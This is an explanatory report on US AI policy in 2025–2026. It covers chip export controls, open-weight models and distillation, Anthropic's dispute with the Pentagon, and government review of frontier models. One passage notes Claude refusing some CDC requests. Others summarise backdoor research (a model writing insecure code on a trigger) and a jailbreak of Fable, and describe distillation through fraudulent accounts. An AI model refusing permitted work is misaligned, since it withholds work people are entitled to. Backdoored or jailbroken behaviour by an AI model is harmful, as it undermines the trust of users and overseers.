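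Its stricter successor, the AI OVERWATCH Act, led by Republican senator Jim Banks, would stop sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Blackwell is newer and faster than the H200. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported that Banks got the measure into the Senate's defence bill in July 2026.

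Then a scandal weakened Nvidia. American prosecutors allege that Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore, helped divert Nvidia's technology to China, which Megaspeed denies. Huang had not disclosed a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive who US officials allege is a Chinese spy. Huang resigned in November, and Nvidia soon reinstated him. Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Trump called him twice during his absence and that Vice President Vance offered to have officials reassure the board.

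On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, although in May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of it. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules and, according to CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, had not knowingly sold to firms that diverted chips.

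The senators used the race argument against Huang. Nvidia and Sacks had defined the race as one for market share, but Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said that it "is not simply about market share". *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) also records Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accusing Huang of "boosting the profits of his company by putting America's national security at risk".

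Scott had endorsed the chip bills that day for the first time. By 9 December the House's final version of the defence bill included the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, which together aim to stop advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching China. Congress expected to pass the defence bill within days. The chip bills had been in preparation for months, and The Business Times credits the criticism of Huang with getting them through.

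### Whose interests the positions served

| Company | Position | How it helped the business | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sell China all but the best chips | Before the controls, China brought in 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue | By autumn 2026 China was about 2 percent of total revenue, and buyers elsewhere wanted more chips than Nvidia could supply |
| Oracle, Microsoft, Google | Remove the diffusion rule's caps | They build data centres abroad | Microsoft wanted to keep the rule's security conditions |
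| Microsoft, Amazon | Pass the GAIN AI Act | They would get scarce chips before Chinese rivals | Microsoft also relies on good relations with Nvidia |
| Anthropic | Tighten the controls | Its Chinese competitors would have fewer chips | It angered the White House and Nvidia, which had agreed to invest up to $10 billion in it |

Microsoft wanted fewer limits on its own exports and more on Nvidia's, and its business interest explains both positions. Nvidia's third-quarter sales to China were $2.4 billion out of a total of $115.8 billion, so its campaign makes commercial sense mainly as a way to keep Chinese programmers using its software. Nvidia also gives this as its security argument, and an outsider cannot tell whether Huang believes the commercial argument or the security one.

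Anthropic's position has changed less than most. Amodei asked for a secure chip supply chain in 2023, before Chinese models were serious competitors. Anthropic also runs many of its models on chips from Google and Amazon, so offending Nvidia is less risky for it than for other developers. Ding notes that Anthropic has hired several of the Biden officials who shaped AI policy. The company may be defending its employees' old work as well as its own interest.

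### The four questions

Nvidia asked for an end to the diffusion rule and for permission to sell the H20, and later better chips, in China. Cloud companies asked for fewer limits on building abroad. Anthropic asked for tighter controls on China and more enforcement.

The companies all claimed that their policies would keep America ahead. For Nvidia, that means the world uses American chips, and for Anthropic it means American models are more capable than Chinese ones. These goals could conflict, because every chip Nvidia sells to China increases both its market share and the computing power Chinese labs have for training models. Anthropic's claim is easier to test because people can compare models, while Nvidia's depends on a forecast of what Huawei will do with customers it cannot yet supply.

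Nvidia had been selling in China long before it made a security argument for doing so, and its first complaints about the controls stressed lost business. Anthropic made its security claim and its policy request together in 2023, but officials had already imposed the controls by then, so Anthropic was supporting an existing policy.

The Biden administration acted on its own view of national security and tightened the rules over Nvidia's objections. Trump gave Nvidia most of what it wanted, though the Gulf deals, trade talks with China and a share of the revenue also gave him reasons to do so. Nvidia gained less from his approval than it had hoped because Beijing limited purchases of the chips. In Congress, the security case for controls had support in both parties throughout. It failed in 2025 against opposition from Nvidia and the White House, but was close to succeeding a year later, after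 a smuggling scandal had damaged Nvidia's credibility.

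## Open-weight models and distillation

Governments can control chips because very few companies can make them. They cannot control an open-weight model in the same way, because anyone can copy it and its developer cannot take it back.

Supporters first defended open-weight releases as good for science and safety. When Meta released its Llama 2 model in July 2023, more than 100 experts, academics and policymakers signed a statement praising the "visibility, scrutiny and trust" that openness would bring. Within a year Meta was also defending openness as a way to keep America ahead of other countries.

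### Meta's case for openness

In February 2024 the NTIA (2024), a Commerce Department agency, requested comments on open-weight models. Meta replied in March, repeating the argument that outside researchers find flaws a company's own staff miss. It added that secrecy gave only an "illusion of security", because closed models could be stolen. It also argued that if the US government restricted American open models, other countries would fill the gap with models that might not reflect American values.

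Meta cited as a precedent the export limits on encryption in early web browsers, which officials eventually dropped. The comparison is fair where equally good foreign models exist. It is weaker on danger, because encryption mostly protects the person using it, while a capable enough model could help someone attack other people. Meta partly accepted this, writing that not every model should be open and that it had held back a speech generator that could impersonate people. It also said a developer might keep a model closed for business reasons.

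Zuckerberg put China at the centre of the argument in an essay of 23 July 2024, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He reasoned that:

1. America's adversaries are good at espionage, a model fits on a small drive, and most technology companies protect theirs poorly.
2. Closing American models would therefore not keep them from China.
3. It would keep them from universities, start-ups and small businesses.
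4. America should build a strong open ecosystem and have its leading companies work closely with the government, to gain a lasting "first-mover advantage".

Siegler, a technology writer who quoted the passage, noted that Zuckerberg could have been much vaguer about China. The risk of theft is a doubtful reason to publish models. Publication gives every rival each new version for free, whereas a thief takes a risk to get one model. Poor security is also a reason to improve security, as Altman urged in his Washington Post article that same week. Chavez, a former Google policy executive, read the two articles as a debate over how tightly America should control its AI. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta does not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away cost it less than it would have cost OpenAI.

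On 30 July the NTIA recommended that the government not restrict open weights for now, but watch for dangerous capabilities. The essay came too late to have much effect on that report, though Meta's March filing may have helped.

On 1 November Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot on an early Llama model, although Meta's licence forbade military use. Three days later Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, lifting a restriction that had bound the Pentagon without stopping the Chinese researchers. Fortune (2024) reported that one of the contractors, Scale AI, was adapting Llama for tasks such as planning operations, and read the announcement partly as an attempt to present Meta's version of openness as the correct one.

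Meta has since become more cautious about its own releases. In March 2025 it told the White House that open models were essential to beating China, but that July Zuckerberg wrote that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). In July 2026 Meta signed a letter against restrictions on open weights, but it has not promised to publish its best models.

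### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token. In the method Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Training reduces −Σ p(x) log q(x), where p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x and q(x) is the student's. This quantity is smallest when the two agree.

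Outsiders usually cannot see a closed model's full probabilities, only its text. They therefore work with answers:

1. They write a large number of prompts, for example programming tasks.
2. They send these to the teacher and record its answers, along with any reasoning it displays.
3. They discard bad answers, for instance by running the code.
4. They train the student to make the remaining answers more probable.

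The teacher can also act as a grader. The student writes several answers, the teacher scores them, and training rewards the better ones.

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competitors, but distillation is not in itself illegal.

### The complaints and the September 2026 advisory

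OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, made the same accusation on television. In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal.

Anthropic published its own complaint that month. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) gives the same figures. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of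 its release.

Anthropic made two security arguments in its complaint. It warned that copied models would lack the originals' safeguards and could help people develop weapons or commit cybercrime. This is plausible, because a company copying a model has little reason to copy its refusals, but users can also strip the safeguards from open models built without copying. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Anthropic also argued that distillation undermines export controls but still requires advanced chips to do at scale. If that is right, tighter controls would slow distillation, though a chip shortage holds a company back less when it can gain more by copying.

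Officials took up the complaint quickly. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" campaigns, and the State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter abroad. The Chinese embassy replied that Beijing attaches "great importance" to protecting intellectual property, TechRadar reported.

On 8 September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and judged that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation. The companies had reached American models through cloud providers, resellers and premium subscriptions shared by teams of developers. The agencies advised American companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share intelligence and subtly alter their models' answers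 to suspected copiers. The agencies probably relied on American developers for much of the detail, such as which models each company queried, because the developers have that information in their logs.

Whether this is theft depends on which conduct is meant. Lichtenberg (2026) described a long debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. American developers argue in court that training on other people's books and articles without permission is fair use, so it is awkward for them to object when others train on their outputs. They can better object to the fake accounts and the evasion of their access rules, which buying a book or reading a website does not involve.

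### How much distillation has helped China

Measuring the effect properly would require training the same model with and without the copied data, which only the Chinese companies could do. Outsiders have to infer the effect from indirect evidence.

If the 16 million exchanges Anthropic counted averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, more than 400 times as many. This comparison understates the value of distilled data, because developers use it late in training, when a fairly small number of good examples can teach a model to reason or use tools. But Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, roughly 1 percent, which is weak evidence that DeepSeek depended on Claude.

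The three agencies went much further, calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Some of their evidence cannot be right as written. Their list of models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had already released R1 in January 2025. It updated V3 several times, so some of the copying may have gone into later versions.

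The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 misleading because it left out the cost of copied data. DeepSeek's report had said the figure covered only the final training run.

Moonshot was accused of using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 in mid-July, so any copied data could have affected only the last stage of training. That stage can still matter a great deal for programming and mathematics.

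DeepSeek's researchers told reviewers for *Nature* in 2025 that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though V3 had trained on web pages that contained AI-written text. Just Security made a milder claim than U.S. agencies did, that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted that neither the agencies nor Anthropic had quantified distillation's role in China's AI sector.

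Each side also has reasons to favour its own account. Officials who defend chip controls need an explanation for Chinese progress other than the failure of those controls, American developers look better if their rivals copied them, and Chinese developers want credit for their engineering. The agencies probably overstate the role of distillation, which cannot supply the chips, engineers and basic training that a strong model also needs. Distillation also seems to leave gaps in a model's abilities. British and American government testers found K3 significantly weaker than other frontier models at hacking, and Kratsios argued that companies relying on distillation may struggle as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

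### The argument over banning Chinese models

OpenAI had raised the idea of restricting Chinese open models, as distinct from American ones, well before K3. Its March 2025 submission asked the government to consider banning Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, according to MLex's *OpenAI calls for US to ban AI models produced by China* (2025). The proposed ban would cover America and its closest allies, and OpenAI gave privacy and security, including theft of intellectual property, as its reasons. OpenAI did not oppose open models in general, and it released open-weight models of its own that August.

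By 2026, American businesses were widely using Chinese models because they were cheap and good. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies* cited Anysphere, the San Francisco maker of the coding tool Cursor, which acknowledged building its latest product on a Moonshot model. K3 made Chinese models more tempting. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that K3 also revived proposals that officials opposed to regulation had blocked in 2025.

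| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Put Chinese developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List | Require a licence for dealings with them | Blocked in 2025, threatened again in July 2026 |
| Security advisory on Chinese developers | Discourage businesses from using their models | Blocked in 2025 |
| Executive order on hosting | Make American hosts of Chinese models guarantee security and accept liability for breaches | Blocked in 2025 |
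| Commerce Department supply-chain rules | Target Chinese open models | Blocked in 2025 |
| China FIREWALL Act | Bar federal agencies from using Chinese models, or buying software built on them | Introduced in the House on 1 October 2026 |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Bar the Pentagon from using models by ten Chinese companies, or models derived from them | Still a proposal in mid-October 2026 |

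Sacks, by then an outside adviser, wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". An anonymous source told Axios that those companies or their allies brought officials a new idea for a ban every three to five months. In the Washington Examiner's *Big AI subsidizes the Left* (2026), Joe Grogan, a former Trump adviser, warned Republicans not to let the companies turn "patriotic language into a protection racket". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he had not taken part in any talks with the administration about a ban, and called distillation a technical issue. His denial covered only himself, and OpenAI's 2025 submission supports part of the charge. Although Sacks had accused DeepSeek of copying in 2025, he could still think that a ban would mainly help OpenAI and Anthropic.

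Nvidia led the opposition. Huang argued that American companies should remain free to use Chinese open models (Liang, 2026, *Jensen Huang, Silicon Valley pushback against ban*). On 24 July Nvidia and 24 other companies published a letter against "premature restrictions" on open weights. The signatories, including Meta and Palantir, warned that restrictions would drive more users to Chinese AI (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign, and none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model (James, 2026, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*). Nvidia sells more chips when businesses run their own models, so the two sides were about equally self-interested.

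Relying on Chinese models carries real risks, but people often confuse them. A business that uses DeepSeek's own app sends its data to a Chinese company, which it can avoid by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers. Hidden flaws in the model are harder to rule out. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that a developer can train a model to write insecure code when a particular cue appears, and that ordinary safety training may not remove this behavior. Nobody has shown that a Chinese developer has done this on purpose.

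In *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warned that Beijing could stop releasing its best models to foreigners, leaving companies that had built on them stuck with old versions. He also worried about start-ups putting sensitive data into foreign models with little scrutiny. But he thought businesses chose Chinese models mainly because they were cheap and easy to adapt, and that America should compete on price and adaptability. A ban would not make American models cheaper, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* pointed out that it would be nearly impossible to enforce against files people can download.

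The White House supported open models but called large-scale covert distillation theft. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table" for companies that carried out such distillation. In August the White House left open models out of its voluntary testing framework. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said officials seemed more afraid of "a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Hess's *US still pinning down AI approach* (2026) reports that a ban was still under discussion later that month.

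*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had neither banned Chinese open models nor put their developers on the Entity List over distillation. Companies were defending themselves against distillation instead. Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the amount of reasoning text outsiders could extract from Claude by 90 to 99 percent, and it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. Sacks suggested that such defences made government action less necessary. Nvidia had invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that released its first open-weight model that month.

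The issue also affected who runs Nvidia. Reuters reported that Trump and Vance pressed for Huang's return in November because they believed he alone protected American open-weight models (*Trump Saw Nvidia's Huang As Protector of Open-Weight AI Models, Report*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *Too big to fail* (Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt, 2026) attributed their intervention to fear for the economy, and both motives may have mattered.

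### The four questions

Meta and Nvidia asked the government not to restrict open-weight models, and Nvidia's request covered Chinese models too. OpenAI asked the government to consider banning Chinese models. Anthropic asked for action against distillation, and in its May 2026 policy paper it asked for a clear law against the practice.

Supporters of open weights argued on security grounds that the world would otherwise build on Chinese models. This is a much better argument for letting American companies publish weights than for letting Americans use Chinese models. The case against Chinese models combined concerns about hidden flaws, data leaks, missing safeguards and theft. Data leaks justify rules for apps and hosted services, and theft justifies action against the companies responsible, but neither is a strong reason to ban a model that a business runs on its own computers.

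Meta had been publishing its research and models for years before it cited China as a main reason to do so, which means its preference for openness came before that argument. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models about six weeks before it asked for limits on Chinese models, and it made the accusation as DeepSeek became a commercial threat. Anthropic had wanted to protect models from theft since 2023, before it had serious Chinese competitors.

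The government left American open models alone under both Biden and Trump. It adopted the companies' complaint about distillation in nearly the same terms, but by mid-October it had not adopted the ban. Officials who disliked regulation blocked the early proposals, and later the administration worried about handing the market to a few closed developers. Businesses had also come to depend on the cheap models, so a ban would have imposed costs on many American companies that the chip controls had not imposed.

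## Federal control over model releases in 2026

In 2026 the administration hesitated to ban Chinese open models but was quicker to restrict American closed ones. Between February and June, it shut Anthropic out of military work, set up a review of new models, and used export law to stop foreigners from using two of them. Until then, it had mostly left developers alone and tried to make the states do the same.

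### Anthropic's limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms for the military forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

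Rita Lin, the federal judge in the Northern District of California who heard one of the later lawsuits, found in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the limits on the military's use of Claude were only promises in a contract. She also found that Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to decide whom to kill, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told officials to put the "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract.

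Hegseth made a serious argument that the law already limits what the armed forces may do, and that voters cannot remove a supplier that adds its own limits. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, also complained that Anthropic had suggested officials call the company whenever they needed an exception, which would work poorly during a battle. But a company may decline to sell a product for a job it expects the product to do badly, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

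On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to military systems and essential to them. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the same time.

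### The supply-chain designation in court

Congress wrote the supply-chain laws because it feared that hostile foreigners would tamper with the computer equipment the government buys. On 3 March, Hegseth signed the formal designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk under two of these laws. Each law has its own procedure for challenging a designation in court, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. As of September, it was the only American company ever to have received the label, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

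| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national-security system | Someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product's design |
| First ruling | 26 March: Lin suspended the designation | 8 April: the appeals court refused to suspend it |
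| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Next step | Government's appeal still open in October | Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case |

Michael had explained the designation in a four-page memo. He warned that Claude was a "black box" that might contain back doors, and that Anthropic could disable or alter it during a war. He also wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic insisted on its terms and engaged "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

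Lin found almost no evidence for the technical claims. Anthropic hands over a finished model and cannot reach it afterwards, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. By the summer the government's lawyers had backed away from the back-door theory and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Officials had also not acted as if they saw Claude as a threat. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the draft contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin ruled that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, which the First Amendment forbids, and had not given it a chance to respond first. She called their case an "empty invocation of national security", but accepted that the Pentagon may buy from whichever AI company it likes.

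The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on much the same facts. Its decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate" in the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read the word as controlling or arranging something skilfully, with or without a bad motive. On that reading, a company that openly designs a model to refuse certain tasks can be a risk, because what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". He wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" such a change to the model, in a passage quoted in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The majority also held that judges should defer more than usual on national security. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", and warned that under the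 majority's reading any contractor able to enforce a limit the Pentagon dislikes becomes a risk.

Katsas's fear has some basis. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though Lin found no sign that anyone there suspected malice, and Anthropic soon worked out a solution. A future version could refuse more, and the Pentagon's tests might not detect the problem. But Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that the two judges in the majority had also relied at the May hearing on the unpredictability of AI in general. That unpredictability applies equally to the OpenAI models the Pentagon had just arranged to buy.

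Much of the industry sided with Anthropic, including employees of OpenAI and Google acting in their own names. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling turns a protection against foreign spying into a way to coerce suppliers. When the association told Congress in 2021 that antitrust bills endangered national security, its members wanted officials to give great weight to security claims, but in 2026 they wanted judges to examine one closely.

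Lin cancelled the ban on Anthropic's business with other agencies and its unrelated business with contractors, but the appeals court let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own work. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to revisit that ruling, arguing that companies otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not answered as of 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected it to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

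### The order that Trump postponed on 21 May

While these lawsuits were under way, officials became worried about a different Anthropic product. On 7 April the company announced Mythos, a model so capable at hacking that it offered access only to selected organisations, which were to find and fix flaws in important software. The White House then reportedly blocked Anthropic from widening that group. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that the White House scrutinised OpenAI's GPT-5.5 less closely, although British government testers had found that model almost as capable.

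Mythos also led officials to draft an executive order on new models in general. Under the draft, developers could volunteer their most advanced models for testing by national-security agencies up to 90 days before release. Trump invited chief executives to a signing on 21 May but postponed it while some were travelling to Washington. He told reporters that "we're leading China" and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

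xAI chief executive Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, all lobbied Trump between Wednesday night and the Thursday morning of the signing, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*. Semafor reported that they succeeded because officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office already sympathised. Sacks had attended briefings that week and reportedly said he would not oppose the plan. He then told Trump that a voluntary review would work as a licence in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

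These accounts come from unnamed sources, and Meta and xAI did not immediately respond to Axios. The lobbyists may have needed little effort to persuade Trump, who one source told Axios "just hates regulation". Government agencies also disagreed, with the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies both wanting to run the tests. A source in the technology industry asked why the Treasury, which has little experience of software flaws, should lead the search for them. The same source also asked whether sharing a model with Washington for 90 days would keep developers from giving it to allied governments that wanted to run their own tests.

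Anthropic and OpenAI supported the order. The leading developers already let a Commerce Department centre test their models, so the order would have changed little for them. It would have put some pressure on competitors to allow testing too, including Meta and xAI, which were developing advanced models of their own. Semafor also reported that OpenAI was pushing for state regulation, with the White House's approval, less than two years after opposing California's SB 1047.

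Sacks's worry about precedent was a better argument than Trump's about China. A voluntary programme can become a requirement, particularly when the agency running it also awards contracts. The review would have delayed the sale of a finished model but not research on the next one, so it threatened a company's revenue more directly than America's lead over China.

Trump also risked annoying many of his supporters. That week more than 60 of them, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed a letter urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, polled Republican voters and found that 87 percent wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security.

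### The orders of 2 and 5 June

Trump signed a weaker version twelve days later. According to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), the review period fell from 90 days in the May draft to 30, reportedly because of lobbying. Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* explains that the order also rules out any compulsory licence or clearance for new models, a provision that directly addressed Sacks's first objection.

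The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to create a classified set of tests for hacking ability, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). They had the same 60 days to set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government early access to such models. Outsiders cannot easily check why a model falls above or below a classified threshold, whereas rules based on computing power are cruder but public.

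Trump also told the Justice Department to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) list other measures to help state and local governments defend themselves. Few people at any company objected to these measures.

On 5 June a national-security directive ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, extending Hegseth's demand of Anthropic to every AI supplier. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that some experts saw the directive as a response to the lawsuits. If so, it made legal sense, because declining to buy a product is much easier to defend in court than calling its maker a saboteur. But a developer that wants federal business now has to give up any say over its model's use in surveillance or weapons,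 even if it knows the model makes mistakes.

### The export directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, the restricted model, but more safeguards against misuse. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to keep every foreign national from using either model.

Officials never published the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that it was most likely an is-informed letter under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly sent it. Such letters work as follows:

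1. Commerce officials decide that something a company does might contribute to the development of weapons of mass destruction. The product need not be on any published control list.
2. They write privately to that company. It now "is informed" that it needs an export licence for the activity.
3. The company must stop until it has the licence, and officials decide whether to grant one.
4. The government does not have to tell anyone else. If the concern is general, officials often issue a public rule later.

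American export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which is why a letter about exports could apply to Anthropic's foreign employees in California.

Commerce had often sent such letters about chips and chipmaking equipment for particular buyers in China, and Nvidia had received two about its processors, but none had been this broad. The new letter covered all foreigners everywhere and a commercial product that had been free of export restrictions. Companies do not usually know their users' nationality, and lawyers at Greenberg Traurig advised developers to consider whether they now needed to. Anthropic decided it could comply only by turning both models off for everyone, so Americans lost access too, much as export limits on encryption had weakened software in the United States in the 1990s.

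According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific reason. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. This concern was plausible because, if Fable has the abilities of Mythos, only its safeguards prevent the public from using it as a powerful hacking tool.

Anthropic answered that this jailbreak was narrow. It mainly involved asking Fable to read a piece of software and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. It had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known, and models such as GPT-5.5 could find them without a jailbreak. The US government had helped test the safeguards before release, and no tester had found a jailbreak that worked generally. Anthropic thought no company could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so the same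 standard would stop nearly all new models. Most of this comes from a company defending its product, but officials published no reply, so Anthropic's account was the only detailed one available.

### The suspicion of retaliation

Many people suspected that officials were again punishing Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had refused the administration's request to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Just Security found no clear reason why officials had singled out Anthropic's models, and noted that Commerce could end the speculation by explaining the threat.

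On 26 June, two weeks after the government restricted Anthropic's model, OpenAI announced that it would release its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI was on good terms with the White House and had taken the Pentagon contract that Anthropic refused, so officials were probably worried about the models rather than retaliating against Anthropic. However, the government made its request to OpenAI before release and issued Anthropic an order afterwards, though Anthropic had apparently turned down a request first.

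Anthropic also had better relations with the security agencies than the lawsuits suggest. Its engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against foreign adversaries. Lin found in August that officials had retaliated against Anthropic in February. That finding makes it reasonable to suspect retaliation in June as well, but does not prove it.

### The terms of release

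On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported the conditions in Lutnick's letter. Anthropic had agreed to:

- look for security risks in its models and deal with them;
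- work with the government on procedures for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick kept the power to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic also said it would give federal testers its frontier models before release, which the order of 2 June had made voluntary. Anthropic had little freedom to refuse, because it had just lost its best product for 18 days and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors would have worried that the government could switch off its models at any time.

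Anthropic tried to turn its promises into rules for everybody. It proposed that developers and security researchers agree on a common scale for jailbreak severity and a shared plan for responding, and said it would work on this with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A common scale would be useful because the June dispute was largely about whether one jailbreak was serious. It would also make it harder for officials to treat Anthropic's models more strictly than others.

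Companies disliked the uncertainty more than the idea of review. Altman wrote of the GPT-5.6 release that "this isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) summarises a Politico report in which an industry lobbyist asked for a formal procedure in place of one-off licences, and an adviser to several frontier developers said the companies were "walking on eggshells" for fear of export controls. Saif Khan, who had worked on technology policy under Biden, called the system opaque and "almost vibes-based". He also said it amounted to a near moratorium on new models, but the ban on Anthropic's new models lasted less than three weeks.
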